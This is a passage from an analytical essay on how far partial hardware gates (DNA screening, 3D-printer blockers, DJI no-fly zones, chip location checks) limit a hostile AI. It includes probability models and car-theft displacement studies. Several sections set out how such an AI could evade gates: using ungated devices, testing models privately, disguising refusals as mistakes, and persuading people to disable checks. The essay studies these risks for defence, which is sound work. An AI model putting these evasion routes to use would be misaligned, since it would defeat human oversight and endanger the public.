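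Whether one device can replace another also depends on the size of the job. One graphics card can run a small AI model, so for that purpose it can replace a rack of chips in a data centre, but not the many thousands of chips a company needs to train a leading model.

*Coverage* is the share of devices able to do a job that are gated. The figure can change a great deal depending on what one counts. Suppose three large suppliers out of thirty handle 90% of all orders, and only those three check them. Then 90% of orders are checked, but an AI looking for a way around the checks would care about the 27 suppliers that are ungated.

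### DNA synthesis

A laboratory can order synthetic DNA from a company or make it itself on a benchtop synthesizer. Companies that screen orders compare each one with a list of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and many also check who the customer is.

Comparing an order with a list is a much weaker check than the proof of safety that Tegmark and Omohundro would require, but a computer can do it now. As Hatfield-Dodds argued in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, nobody can yet write such a proof of safety, which would have to go down to the level of quantum chemistry. A proof gate could use the same list, and proving that an order matches nothing on it would be easy, but a harmful sequence that nobody had listed would still pass.

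The share of the market that screens is probably large, but it is hard to estimate precisely. Many of the largest providers screen and record orders voluntarily, according to an open letter of June 2026, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*. Its signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and leaders of American DNA manufacturers, according to FAI (2026), a think tank that helped to organise it. The newsletter The Counterfactual describes voluntary screening as inconsistent. Neither the letter nor the newsletter gives a percentage. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) aim for more than 80% of companies selling synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers by 2030, which suggests that fewer do so now. Large companies are the most likely to screen, so the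 share of orders screened is probably higher than the share of companies that screen.

No country legally required DNA providers to screen when The Counterfactual reviewed the rules earlier in 2026. The European Commission has included screening in a proposed biotechnology law, according to ARI (2026), an American advocacy group. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes similar efforts in the UK and New Zealand, and suggests that American rules could spread abroad because foreign companies want to sell to American buyers.

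The United States has gone furthest, by attaching conditions to research money. In 2024 it told recipients of federal life-science funding to buy only from providers that screen, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. An executive order of May 2025 called for revising or replacing that framework, and the White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026. Under the new policy, described in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, suppliers to federally funded researchers will have to use screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check their customers and report flagged orders. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.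 That gives colleagues a reason to watch one another, which may also help against the human route. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

Its treatment of benchtop machines is the closest any of the four cases comes to a gate. Except in limited offline use, a synthesizer sold under the policy must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised. So the machine stays idle by default, like the factory's valve, but a comparison with a list unlocks it.

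But the policy doesn't bind private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal money. A supplier that serves both kinds of customer may screen everybody, and a manufacturer may build one model of synthesizer for all buyers, but neither has to. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Two bills in Congress would extend the duty to the whole American market. One, the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), would have the Commerce Department write the rules. Neither had become law when NTI's article appeared in November.

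Older synthesizers are a second gap. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, cites a warning from Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University that the policy applies only to newly made synthesizers, while many older ones are already in laboratories. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy them back but doesn't require it. Gronvall adds that scientists have many ways to alter DNA without making it from scratch. If so, even complete coverage of synthesizers would leave those methods uncovered. Drew Endy of Stanford still regards the move from voluntary to verified screening as real progress, and that seems right, because it makes the easiest purchases harder.

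In December 2026 a privately funded buyer can therefore still legally get DNA from an American company that doesn't screen, if the buyer can find one. Monrad and colleagues want to keep such companies hard to find. Another of their goals for 2030 is "strategic ambiguity", meaning that policies and public statements shouldn't let a bad actor easily work out which providers might let an order through. If 80% of companies screened and a buyer picked at random from a great many, the buyer would be refused four times on average before reaching a company that didn't screen, and any company that refused might call the authorities.

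### 3D printers

Two American states passed laws in 2026 to stop 3D printers from making gun parts. Neither law has changed what a printer will print.

New York was first, with a law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in May, according to The Reload's *New York Bans Digital Gun Files* (2026). The law sets up a ban on selling 3D printers that lack technology to block the printing of a gun's frame or receiver, the parts that hold the rest together. Buyers with state and federal firearms-industry licences are exempt. The Reload says the blocking technology has yet to be developed. As of July, the rules had not taken effect, according to Mir's *Don’t Repeat NY’s 3D Printing Blunder* (2026).

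California's law, AB 2047, followed in September. An earlier version came close to describing a gate. Under that version, the printer would not start a job until an algorithm had evaluated the file, according to 3D Printing Industry. The June 2026 version also required the state's Department of Justice to keep a list of approved printers (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)*, 2026).

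The final law requires much less. According to CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), the department must check every quarter, starting by July 2027, whether the standards body ASTM International has published a standard for blocking technology. If it has, the department has 24 months to write rules, and printers sold in the state must then comply. If no standard exists on 1 July 2029, the department can stop checking. The ban might therefore begin as late as summer 2031, or never. Legislators also dropped a proposal to criminalise disabling the blocker to make guns. Existing printers are exempt (Morales, 2026, *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law*). Washington state has considered a similar bill.

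Lieb (2026), in *Some people are making guns with 3D printers*, cites an industry estimate that the number of 3D printers worldwide has grown from about 30,000 in 2012 to more than 3 million, and that some models now cost only several hundred dollars. Almost none of these printers have a blocker, and the share that do would stay low for some time even if every new printer had one from tomorrow.

The objection about open-source printers is harder to answer than the one about old stock. A printer's firmware, the built-in software that turns a design file into movements of the print head, is open source on many printers. Anyone can read it, change it and install the new version, so an owner can remove a blocker that is part of the firmware. A legislature could require makers to lock their machines, but that would also restrict hobbyists and researchers who change the firmware for harmless reasons.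 3DTested's *California bill would restrict 3D printer sales to state-approved models* (2026) warned that the original bill would probably make modified firmware and open-source software illegal. The final law regulates sales, which reduces that concern but also limits the law's effect on people who build or modify their own machines.

Udinmwen (2026), in *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*, also reports a concern that the technology could mistake ordinary machine parts for gun components. This is plausible, because a file describes a shape, and the same tube or bracket can have several uses. If a printer often refused harmless jobs, its owner would have the same motive to get around the restriction that German machine operators have to defeat their guards.

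A person who wants a gun doesn't need a printer. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that opposes these laws, calls printed guns rare and impractical in *We Can Still Stop California's 3D Printer Surveillance Scheme* (2026). Lieb cites Justice Department figures that suggest a growing problem. Police reported recovering about 1,600 privately made guns in crimes in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023. But the figures don't show how many of those guns came from printers, so we can't tell from them how much a perfect blocker would achieve.

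### Drones

Many drones had a working check for about ten years, until their maker, the Chinese company DJI, removed it. DJI is the world's largest maker of civilian drones, and in 2013 it introduced a system to keep its drones out of places such as airports and prisons. By 2015, the drones compared their satellite position with a map of restricted zones and by default would not enter those zones or take off inside them (Fortune, 2015). Users with verified accounts could unlock some of the zones.

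In January 2025 DJI replaced its own map in the United States with official data from the Federal Aviation Administration and turned the no-fly zones into "Enhanced Warning Zones". The pilot now sees an alert in the app but can still fly. DJI had done the same in the UK, Germany, France and Belgium a year earlier.

DJI (2025) gave its reasons in a public statement. At first, drones were new and there were few rules, but regulators have since drawn their own maps, and most drones must now broadcast an identity signal, known as Remote ID, which makes it easier to catch offenders. DJI also cited the legal principle that the operator is ultimately responsible. heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones* raises another possible motive, American restrictions on importing some DJI drones, but describes their role as unclear. DJI made the change earlier in Europe,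 which suggests that American politics wasn't the whole explanation.

These reasons make sense for managing human pilots, most of whom want to obey the rules or at least fear a fine. They don't apply to a hostile AI, because it would ignore the warning, and Remote ID would lead the police to whoever the AI had hired to fly the drone.

DJI's check was voluntary. Because DJI dominated the market, coverage could rise or fall quickly when the company added or removed a feature. Owners get the new map by pressing "Update" in the app, so a drone that nobody has updated may still enforce the old zones. Even when the check was strictest, a determined buyer could choose another brand or build a drone from hobby parts.

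### AI chips

The existing control on AI chips restricts who can buy them. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have repeatedly evaded the rules. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that they moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is as much computing power as one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. A check built into the chip would still apply after the chip was resold, when an export licence no longer does.

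Location verification is the check closest to adoption. In one version, a server in a known place sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within four milliseconds means the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. As long as the chip's signing key stays inside it, the owner can't make the chip appear closer than it is. Dorsey (2026) says in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have demonstrated this kind of check on Nvidia's H100 chips.

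People disagree about whether it would work on a large scale. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but Congressman Bill Foster says Nvidia representatives told him privately that they could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster co-sponsors the tracking bill, so he isn't neutral, and he has nothing in writing, but the H100 demonstration makes his account more believable. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, argues that the check needs only added software, because chips already report data such as temperature. If so, unlike most hardware checks, it could be added to chips already in data centres.

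A House committee approved a version of the bill, the Chip Security Act, in March 2026. In November negotiators were still working on it as part of the annual defence bill, with a final text due in December. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's version, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad. The mechanism could be a location signal or an occasional inspection of the building where the chips are supposed to be. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the text calls for "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be unannounced. The criticism is fair because an owner who knows the date can move chips beforehand.

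Even the strictest version would do little against a hostile AI. A location check shows a regulator where a chip is but doesn't control what it computes. The requirement also would not apply to chips that stay in the United States, where an AI could rent some. Controlling what a chip computes needs rules enforced on the chip, as in the flexHEG designs described earlier. No law requires such controls, and almost no AI chips have them.

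Future chips are different because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produced over 90% of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. No other product among the four has such a chokepoint. Even so, CSIS reports an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. If TSMC agreed to make only gated chips, any that a front company bought would still be gated.

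### Makers, home-building and chokepoints

The table compares the four. The entries on building one's own are rough judgements, since nobody has measured it in a comparable way.

| Equipment | Makers | Building one's own | Chokepoint | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA synthesis | Many suppliers, of which the largest mostly screen | Hard without specialist skills and supplies | Partial: DNA companies and makers of benchtop machines | Voluntary screening; US rule for federally funded buyers in full force from October 2027 |
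| 3D printers | Many | Easy, with standard parts and open-source software | None | No working blocker required anywhere in the US |
| Drones | One very large, many smaller | Fairly easy, with hobby parts | Weak: DJI | Warnings in place of enforced zones |
| Advanced AI chips | A few designers, one dominant manufacturer | Practically impossible | Strong: TSMC | Export controls; no required rules on the chip |

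How easily people can build a device themselves matters more than how many companies sell it. With enough effort, a government might get every printer company to comply, but it can't do that with everyone who can build a printer using basic tools and an internet connection. Gates on printers are therefore the most vulnerable to ungated substitutes. Drones come next, because DJI's size would help a gate only while DJI was willing or obliged to keep it. The factory's valve belongs in the same group, because any plumbing supplier sells an ordinary one.

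The devices with the clearest rules are among the hardest to cover. A proof gate for drones could handle "stay out of this zone" about as easily as the tank's 9,000-litre rule, because it is a statement about coordinates. "Make nothing that can harm people" is the rule everybody would like for DNA, and although nobody can write it down exactly, DNA has a better chokepoint than drones do.

DNA synthesis therefore falls between the devices that have an ungated substitute and those that don't. Most buyers depend on a few specialist companies, and Monrad and colleagues regard synthetic DNA as an outstanding chokepoint for governing biotechnology. Benchtop machines weaken that chokepoint because they move production out of companies that can refuse an order and into laboratories that might not refuse it. How much they weaken it depends largely on whether manufacturers fit the new check to every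 machine or only to those that federally funded laboratories buy.

For large computing jobs, advanced AI chips are the hardest of the gated devices to replace with ungated equipment. To train a leading model on ungated chips, an AI would need a large number of working chips, plus the buildings and power to run them. Once TSMC's new output was gated, the chips would have to come from a shrinking pool of old stock. The 450,000 smuggled chips show that such a pool can be large, at least for a government-sized effort. For small jobs, AI chips are the easiest of the devices to replace. People already run open models on ordinary consumer hardware, so an AI that needed only enough computing power to run a copy of itself might be able to use the same hardware, if it were small enough to fit.

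Tegmark and Omohundro's priorities partly match this order. They would first secure nuclear weapons and hazardous biology laboratories, then the chips that run advanced AI, along with the chip factories and supply chains. Few people can build most of these themselves. Their longer list of devices to gate includes drones, which would require many more people to cooperate.

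## How much does partial coverage help?

Partial coverage helps very little against an AI that knows which devices are ungated and needs only one of them. It helps much more if the AI has to guess which devices are gated, or if its job needs many machines at once. A small model makes the size of these differences easier to see. Its numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones for proof gates.

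### The cheapest route

Suppose an AI wants to flood the factory and knows every way of doing it. Each route has a cost, which includes money, time and the risk of exposure. Before the owners fit a gate, the AI can simply command the valve to open, at a cost of 1. Afterwards it has three options:

- use an ungated device, such as a hired pump, at a cost of 5
- get a person to alter the gate or open the valve by hand, at a cost of 20
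- break the gate, for example through a flaw in the proof checker, at a cost of 100

The AI takes the easiest route, so the gate raises the difficulty of causing a flood from 1 to 5. Breaking the gate would have a difficulty of 100, but this makes no difference because the AI doesn't have to break it. If every pump and valve that could do the job had a gate, the easiest route would be through a person, with a difficulty of 20. Stronger gates couldn't raise this further, because the AI would still go through a person.

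How much coverage helps depends on the AI's budget. The single gate stops an AI with a budget of 3. An AI with a budget of 10 fails only if coverage is universal, and an AI with a budget of 50 succeeds even then.

Operations researchers call this kind of problem network interdiction. *Shortest‐Path Network Interdiction* (Israeli and Wood, 2002) studies a planner with a limited budget who destroys or lengthens links in a network to make an opponent's shortest path as long as possible. The planner has to work out the opponent's best reply to each plan before choosing one.

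Suppose the factory's owners can gate the pumps (raising the cost of that route from 5 to 100), supervise staff more closely (raising the cost of the human route from 20 to 40) or improve the proof checker (raising the cost of breaking the gate from 100 to 300). If they can afford only one measure, they should gate the pumps, which raises the cost of causing a flood from 5 to 20. Either of the other measures alone would leave it at 5. Once the pumps have gates, closer supervision raises the cost from 20 to 40.

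*Supermodularity and Submodularity in Network Interdiction* (2026) works out when measures reinforce each other like this and when they make each other less useful. The answer depends on the layout of the network, whatever the distances. Measures on the same route can be redundant. If the pump route has a distance of 3 for finding a contractor and 2 for getting him into the building, adding 20 to either step is enough to make the AI switch to the human route, and adding 20 to the other step as well would have no further effect.

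The same method works for risk. The chances of passing each step unnoticed multiply along a route, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. *New solution approaches for the maximum-reliability stochastic network interdiction problem* (2017) notes that finding the safest route is therefore the same as finding the shortest one, if the planner knows where the opponent starts and finishes and no step is certain to fail. If the AI has a 90% chance of passing one step unnoticed and a 50% chance of passing the next, it has a 45% chance of passing both, so it would prefer a single step with a 60% chance.

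### The lowest stretch of the dike

Economists have studied the same minimum as a problem of cooperation. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) defines a "weakest-link" good as one that a community gets only as much of as its smallest contributor provides. *Weakest-Link Attacker-Defender Games With Multiple Attack Technologies* (Arce, Kovenock and Roberson, 2012) retells Hirshleifer's example of a round island where each resident builds a stretch of dike. If 99 stretches are three metres high and one is half a metre, the whole island is protected only against water up to half a metre high.

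An attacker who needs to get past only one device has an advantage even when every device has some defence. If 100 gates each independently have a 99% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is only about 37%. *Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) analyses a defender who must hold every front against an attacker who needs to win only one. With many fronts, the defender's payoff falls to zero, even if defence has the advantage on each front.

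The island is a harsh comparison, though, because the sea flows over any low stretch, while an AI may not know where the ungated devices are. Hirshleifer (1985), in a correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot*, gives a formula for cases between the two extremes, which ranks contributions from smallest to largest and gives each a weight. A weakest-link good puts all the weight on the smallest contribution, while an ordinary sum weights them all equally. An AI with partial knowledge of which devices are ungated is somewhere in between.

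### When the AI has to guess

In many interdiction models, the attacker sees the defences before choosing a route. Arce and colleagues find this implausible in most applications, because defenders can often hide their resources or move them around at random. Owners can't move gates between valves every day, but they might be able to hide which valves have one.

Suppose a share c of devices is gated and the AI tries one at random. If the device is ungated, the AI succeeds. If it is gated, it refuses the command, and with probability q somebody investigates and ends the attempt. Otherwise the AI tries another device. Its chance of success, S, is the chance of succeeding on the first try plus the chance of being free to start again, multiplied by S:

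S = (1 − c) + c(1 − q)S

Solving for S gives:

S = (1 − c) / ((1 − c) + cq)

If half of refusals end the attempt (q = 0.5), the AI succeeds 67% of the time at 50% coverage, 18% at 90% and 2% at 99%. The owners would do much worse against an informed AI, but these results depend heavily on the alarm. If only one refusal in twenty ends the attempt (q = 0.05), the AI succeeds 69% of the time at 90% coverage and 17% at 99%. To limit its chance of success to 1%, the owners would need about 99.5% coverage when q is 0.5 and 99.95% when q is 0.05. If nobody investigates refusals, the AI will eventually find an ungated device at any coverage below 100%.

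The formula also assumes that an investigation stops the AI for good. If fifty AI systems each made one independent attempt with a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 63%.

Shavell (1991), in *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft*, explains why it matters whether attackers can see a defence. Iron bars on a window may send a burglar next door. A safe inside the house can't do that, because the burglar doesn't know it is there. But if every house has a safe, burglary becomes less profitable and burglars attempt it less often. Lojack, a hidden car tracker, may also protect people who don't own one, according to *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*. In Mexico, however, thieves knew which models had Lojack, and some thefts moved to unprotected cars, as Gonzalez-Navarro (2013) found in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities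 in Auto Theft*.

Hidden gates could deter an AI in the same way. With q at 0.5 and 90% coverage, it would fail 4.5 times for every success, so an attempt would make sense only if the AI valued success more than 4.5 times as much as it valued avoiding failure. At 99% coverage the ratio would be about 50, but neither level would deter an AI that had nothing to lose by failing.

Gates would be hard to keep hidden for long. Manufacturers would probably fit them to whole product lines, and regulators might publish lists of approved models. An AI could also have somebody buy one of each model and test it in private, where a refusal would alert nobody. After finding one ungated model, it would no longer have to guess. If 30% of attackers already knew where to look, the average success rate at 90% coverage would be about 43% instead of 18%. Raising coverage to 99% would only lower the rate to 31%,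 because the informed attackers would still succeed every time.

Inspections are easier to keep unpredictable. *Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction* models an inspector who can watch one link in a network and a smuggler who has to cross the network. Suppose a factory has two service entrances and one inspector, who would detect a saboteur 80% of the time at the front and 40% at the back. If the inspector always stands at the front, the saboteur can enter at the back with no risk of detection. If the inspector chooses at random, standing at the front a third of the time and at the back otherwise, the saboteur faces a 27% chance of detection at either entrance.

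The saboteur should also be unpredictable, using the front a third of the time in this example. Arce and colleagues likewise find that an attacker with two methods shouldn't always use the more efficient one, and should sometimes not attack at all. So an AI might not always take the route that looks easiest if it expects the owners to be watching that route.

### Jobs that need many machines

Flooding a factory may take one pump, but some jobs need many machines. Suppose a computing job takes 100 machine-days and there are 1,000 suitable machines. With no gates, an AI that controlled them all could finish in 2.4 hours. With 90% coverage, it would have 100 machines and need a day. With 99% coverage, it would have ten machines and need ten days.

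| Coverage | Informed AI that needs one device | Guessing AI, q = 0.5 | Guessing AI, q = 0.05 | Time for a job of 100 machine-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 67% | 95% | 0.2 days |
| 90% | 100% | 18% | 69% | 1 day |
| 99% | 100% | 2% | 17% | 10 days |

The percentages are chances of success, and the column for an informed AI assumes that it can afford the ungated route.

Delay helps only if somebody might notice the job and stop it; otherwise the AI just finishes later. If the chance of being noticed and stopped is 10% a day, the AI has a 90% chance of finishing a one-day job and a 35% chance of finishing a ten-day one. At 99.9% coverage, it would have a single machine and need 100 days, with about a 0.003% chance of finishing.

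The model assumes that the AI can get hold of every ungated machine and divide the work perfectly among them, which favors the AI. But it also assumes that the job always takes 100 machine-days, and this favors the defenders because the AI might find a more efficient method. If the AI found one ten times as efficient, 99% coverage would delay it by one day instead of ten, the same delay as 90% coverage with the original method.

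Partial coverage reduces accidents in proportion to the number of gates. If 1,000 valves each have a 0.1% chance of a preventable accident in a year, the owners can expect one such accident a year. Gates on 900 of the valves would reduce that to one every ten years.

### Asking one person after another

Even universal coverage leaves the human route, and a similar model applies to it. Suppose an AI asks people one at a time to disable a gate. Each person complies with probability s, reports the request with probability r, or ignores it, in which case the AI asks somebody else. One report ends the attempt. The AI's chance of finding a helper before anyone reports it is:

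s / (s + r)

If 1% of people comply and 20% report, the AI succeeds 4.8% of the time. If 5% comply and 5% report, it succeeds half the time. Few people comply in either case, so the AI's chance of success depends mostly on how compliance compares with reporting. Owners could therefore gain a lot by making reports easy and acting on them. If they ignored half the reports in the first case, the AI's chance would rise from 4.8% to 9.1%.

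The formula assumes that the AI never runs out of people to ask. A factory with only two technicians is safer. With the 1% and 20% figures, the AI's chance there would be about 1.8%. With 5% for both, it would be 9.5%, compared with 50% if the supply of people were endless. A widely used device with thousands of technicians is closer to what the formula assumes. The trial with dummy gates described earlier could measure both s and r.

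Requiring two people to cooperate helps a great deal if they decide independently. If the AI has to make two separate searches, such as one among technicians and one among managers, its chance of success is squared, so the 4.8% becomes 0.2% and the 50% becomes 25%.

But the same AI would be trying to persuade both people, so their decisions might not be independent. Suppose it has a story that succeeds 80% of the time in half of all factories and 20% of the time in the other half, perhaps because some factories are used to urgent repairs. Its average chance with one person is still 50%. Its chance with two is the average of 64% and 4%, or 34%, compared with 25% if their decisions were independent. If the story worked on everybody in half the factories and nobody in the rest, the chance with two people would be 50%, and the second person would add no protection.

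An AI could also learn from the first conversation or get the first person to vouch for the request. For example, a manager who wouldn't trust a stranger's email might trust a technician who has worked there for ten years.

### Would owners fit enough gates by themselves?

Owners decide whether to buy gates, and their reasons may not lead to good coverage. People tend to provide too little of anything that benefits everybody, but Hirshleifer is fairly optimistic about weakest-link goods. The shortfall is smaller when each person's contribution is essential, because nobody can leave the job to the others.

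*System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian) shows that if everyone has the same costs and benefits, the best outcome they can reach voluntarily is also the best for the group. Otherwise, the person who gains least relative to the cost determines how reliable the system is. Suppose nine of ten companies would each choose a level of security that keeps attackers out 90% of the time, but the tenth has higher costs and would choose 60%. All ten settle at 60%, since extra effort by the other nine would achieve nothing. When costs vary, adding companies tends to make the system less reliable, because one of them is more likely to have very high costs.

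A related theory explains why owners might buy no gates at all. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) finds that when identical firms can harm one another, there are often two stable outcomes, one in which every firm invests in protection and one in which none does.

Suppose two laboratories in one city each have an ungated DNA synthesizer with a 10% chance of causing an outbreak. Any outbreak would cost each laboratory 1,000, and a second one would do no further damage. A gate costs 95 and removes the risk from one machine. If the other laboratory has a gate, buying one is worthwhile because it prevents an expected loss of 100. If the other laboratory doesn't have one, there is a 10% chance that its machine will cause the damage anyway, so buying a gate prevents an expected loss of only 90. Both laboratories might therefore refuse to buy and face an expected loss of 190 each,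 when buying two gates would cost them only 95 each.

With 30 other ungated laboratories in the city, the gate would be worth only about 4 to its owner (100 × 0.9³⁰), because an outbreak would almost certainly start at one of the others. Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, describe the same effect in computer networks, where the incentive to protect one machine approaches zero as the number of unprotected machines grows.

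One large participant can sometimes change the outcome. In Heal and Kunreuther's example of three airlines, screening bags costs 85. While the airline most likely to pass on a bomb doesn't screen, screening is worth at most 71.25 to each of the other two. Once it does, screening is worth at least 90 to each of them, so both invest. Persuading the right company could therefore achieve more than persuading several others.

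Heal and Kunreuther also consider attackers who choose the least protected target. As more airlines invest in security, the rest become likelier targets, which gives them more reason to invest too. The same effect should encourage owners to gate their devices if they are harmed when somebody misuses an ungated one. The effect is much weaker if the victims are strangers, as they usually would be with a dangerous virus.

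Some kinds of protection can't set off this chain reaction. Heal and Kunreuther (2004), in *Interdependent Security*, give the example of a fully effective vaccine. Each vaccination makes the disease rarer, so the next person has less reason to get one. A gate on a laboratory's synthesizer is more like the paper's example of airline security, because it doesn't protect the staff from a virus made elsewhere. In 1988 terrorists checked in a bomb in Malta, where security was weak, and it passed through Frankfurt and London without inspection before destroying Pan Am Flight 103.

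### What a more capable AI would change

A more capable AI probably wouldn't have to guess which devices were ungated. It could read manuals, compare models and work out which older devices were still in use. For any job that takes only one device, coverage would then have to be almost complete to do much good. A few ungated devices would be tolerable only if they were very hard to reach or somebody watched each one closely.

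The AI system could also make refusals look innocent, for example by sending commands that resemble ordinary mistakes, which would lower q. If it became more persuasive, more people would comply and fewer would report it. If compliance rose from 1% to 5% and reporting fell from 20% to 5%, it would be about ten times as likely to succeed, even though 95% of people still wouldn't help.

Lower costs for the attacker could make an attack worth attempting. In a model where the outcome depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts, Varian finds that the attacker gives up if the defender has the lower ratio of cost to benefit. If the attacker has the lower ratio, the defender has to make the greatest possible effort and still faces attack. A factory that nobody bothered to attack might therefore come under constant attack if an AI could run thousands of conversations cheaply.

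Physical limits are harder for an AI to remove. It can make better use of the ungated machines that exist, but it is limited to those until it can build or buy more. Partial coverage can therefore be enough for jobs that need a lot of equipment, as long as someone is watching for such jobs. If one machine in 1,000 were ungated, an AI would need 100 days for the computing job in the table, but it could flood the factory right away with one ungated pump.

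## What happened when earlier checks covered only some equipment?

Checks that covered only some equipment have usually protected it well but shifted part of the problem to unchecked equipment. In the best-measured case, an anti-theft device on new cars in the Netherlands, car theft fell by about 40% after accounting for this shift. Professional car thieves and terrorists most resemble the patient planner in the bypass argument. The evidence suggests that checks deterred them less than they deterred joyriders, and that some of them changed their methods.

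Criminologists call it *displacement* when a thief moves from protected targets to unprotected ones, finds another way to attack the same target, or turns to a different crime. Cars and aircraft are the closest comparisons with gates, because governments introduced checks on them at known dates and officials kept records before and after.

### Steering locks

A steering lock stops a car's steering from turning once the driver removes the ignition key. West Germany introduced these locks much faster than Britain did. From July 1961, German law required an anti-theft device on new cars and all but the slowest new motorcycles. Owners of older ones had until the end of June 1962 to add the device. Manufacturers chose steering locks to meet the requirement. Britain reached a voluntary agreement with manufacturers that covered only new cars and took full effect in January 1971.

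*Crime As Opportunity*, a 1976 Home Office study by Mayhew, Clarke and colleagues, examined London police records of up to 920 cars stolen in 1969, before the agreement, and up to 920 stolen in 1973. Cars up to three years old made up 20.9% of the 1969 sample and 5.1% of the 1973 sample, although their share of cars on the road had risen slightly, from 34% to 37%. These figures imply that a newer car was about half as likely to be stolen as an older car in 1969, and less than a tenth as likely in 1973.

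However, older cars' risk of theft nearly doubled. Vehicle thefts nationwide were 42% higher in 1973 than in 1969, according to Webb's *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft*, a 1994 comparison of three countries.

Mayhew and colleagues concluded that the locks had probably sent some thieves to older cars. They ruled out a general loss of interest in new vehicles, because new models made up a growing share of stolen motorcycles and commercial vehicles, which the agreement didn't cover. But car theft had been rising since the early 1960s, so the risk to older cars would probably have increased anyway. The study can't show how much of the increase came from displacement.

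Germany's apparently much greater success was largely due to a change in which thefts were counted. Mayhew and colleagues reported that car theft there fell by 62% between 1960 and 1963, and they argued that a government has to secure a whole class of property at once to get much benefit. But Webb explains that the German figures included motorcycles before 1963 and left them out afterwards. Thefts of all motor vehicles had fallen by only 20%.

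Even so, a fall of 20% is much better than Britain's rise, and thefts stayed near that lower level until the end of the decade, although the number of vehicles grew. The theft rate for vehicles with four or more wheels, mostly cars, kept falling through the 1970s.

Some of the difference between Germany and Britain may come from better German locks rather than wider coverage. Germany tested its locks centrally, while Britain did not. A 1971 London police report claimed that traffic officers could get past many British locks when they needed to move illegally parked cars.

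German thieves also took more and more mopeds and motorcycles, which accounted for 70% of vehicle thefts by 1980. The law exempted the slowest mopeds, so thieves may have switched to vehicles without a lock. Or the locks may not have worked on two-wheelers, since a thief can put more force on handlebars than on a steering wheel and can carry off a light moped.

In the 1980s, after Germany introduced a helmet law, motorcycle and moped theft fell steeply, and Webb found no sign of thieves moving back to cars. This suggests that few moped thieves were car thieves waiting for a chance to steal cars again. Webb thinks that protecting almost every car at once may have destroyed a culture of car theft among young people. Nobody tested this directly, but it makes sense that a teenager who had never found an easy car to steal would be less likely to learn how.

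Helmet laws work as a check on motorcycle theft because a thief who hasn't brought a helmet is easy to spot, and they cover every motorcycle from the first day. In London, thefts of two-wheelers fell from 5,280 in the year before Britain's helmet rule of June 1973 to 3,997 in the year after, while thefts of other motor vehicles rose by 35%. Mayhew and colleagues thought thieves who switched from motorcycles might account for a small part of that rise.

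The share of British cars with a lock grew as drivers scrapped older cars. Mayhew and colleagues expected it to reach 81% in London by 1980. To keep taking as many unprotected cars as in 1973, thieves would then have to take one in every 13 each year, up from one in 32. That rate seemed implausibly high, so the researchers expected casual theft to decline.

The vehicle theft rate in England and Wales never fell, but its growth slowed, from 169 thefts per 10,000 vehicles in 1980 to 204 in 1990. Over the same period, the rate of theft *from* vehicles doubled, from 154 to 319. *Reducing criminal opportunity*, a later UK government review, credits steering locks with checking the rise in vehicle theft. Webb warns that some of the increase in theft from vehicles reflects better reporting, and that the spread of car stereos gave thieves more to take. Some thieves may have switched from taking cars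 to taking their contents, but these figures can't show how many.

### Engine immobilisers

Comparing new cars with old ones is a weak test of their locks, because the cars also differ in other ways. For example, poorer people are more likely to own older cars and to park them in the street in areas with more crime. A Dutch study of a later device dealt with this problem much better.

An electronic immobiliser stops a car's engine from starting without the right key. The European Union required one in every new car from October 1998, and many manufacturers installed them before then. In the Netherlands, the share of new cars with an immobiliser rose from about 20% in 1994 to 100% in 1998.

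In *The Engine Immobilizer*, a draft of a paper they later published, Van Ours and Vollaard (2013) analysed Dutch theft records for 24 car models from 1995 to 2008. The models got immobilizers in different years, so the researchers could separate the device's effect from those of a car's age, its model and the national trend in theft.

The main estimate is that the natural logarithm of the theft rate was 0.72 lower for cars with an immobiliser than for cars without one. This is a reduction of about 51% (1 − e^−0.72), not 72% as the draft states. The raw figures support the lower number, since thieves took 1.87 of every 1,000 cars with the device each year and 3.89 of every 1,000 without it.

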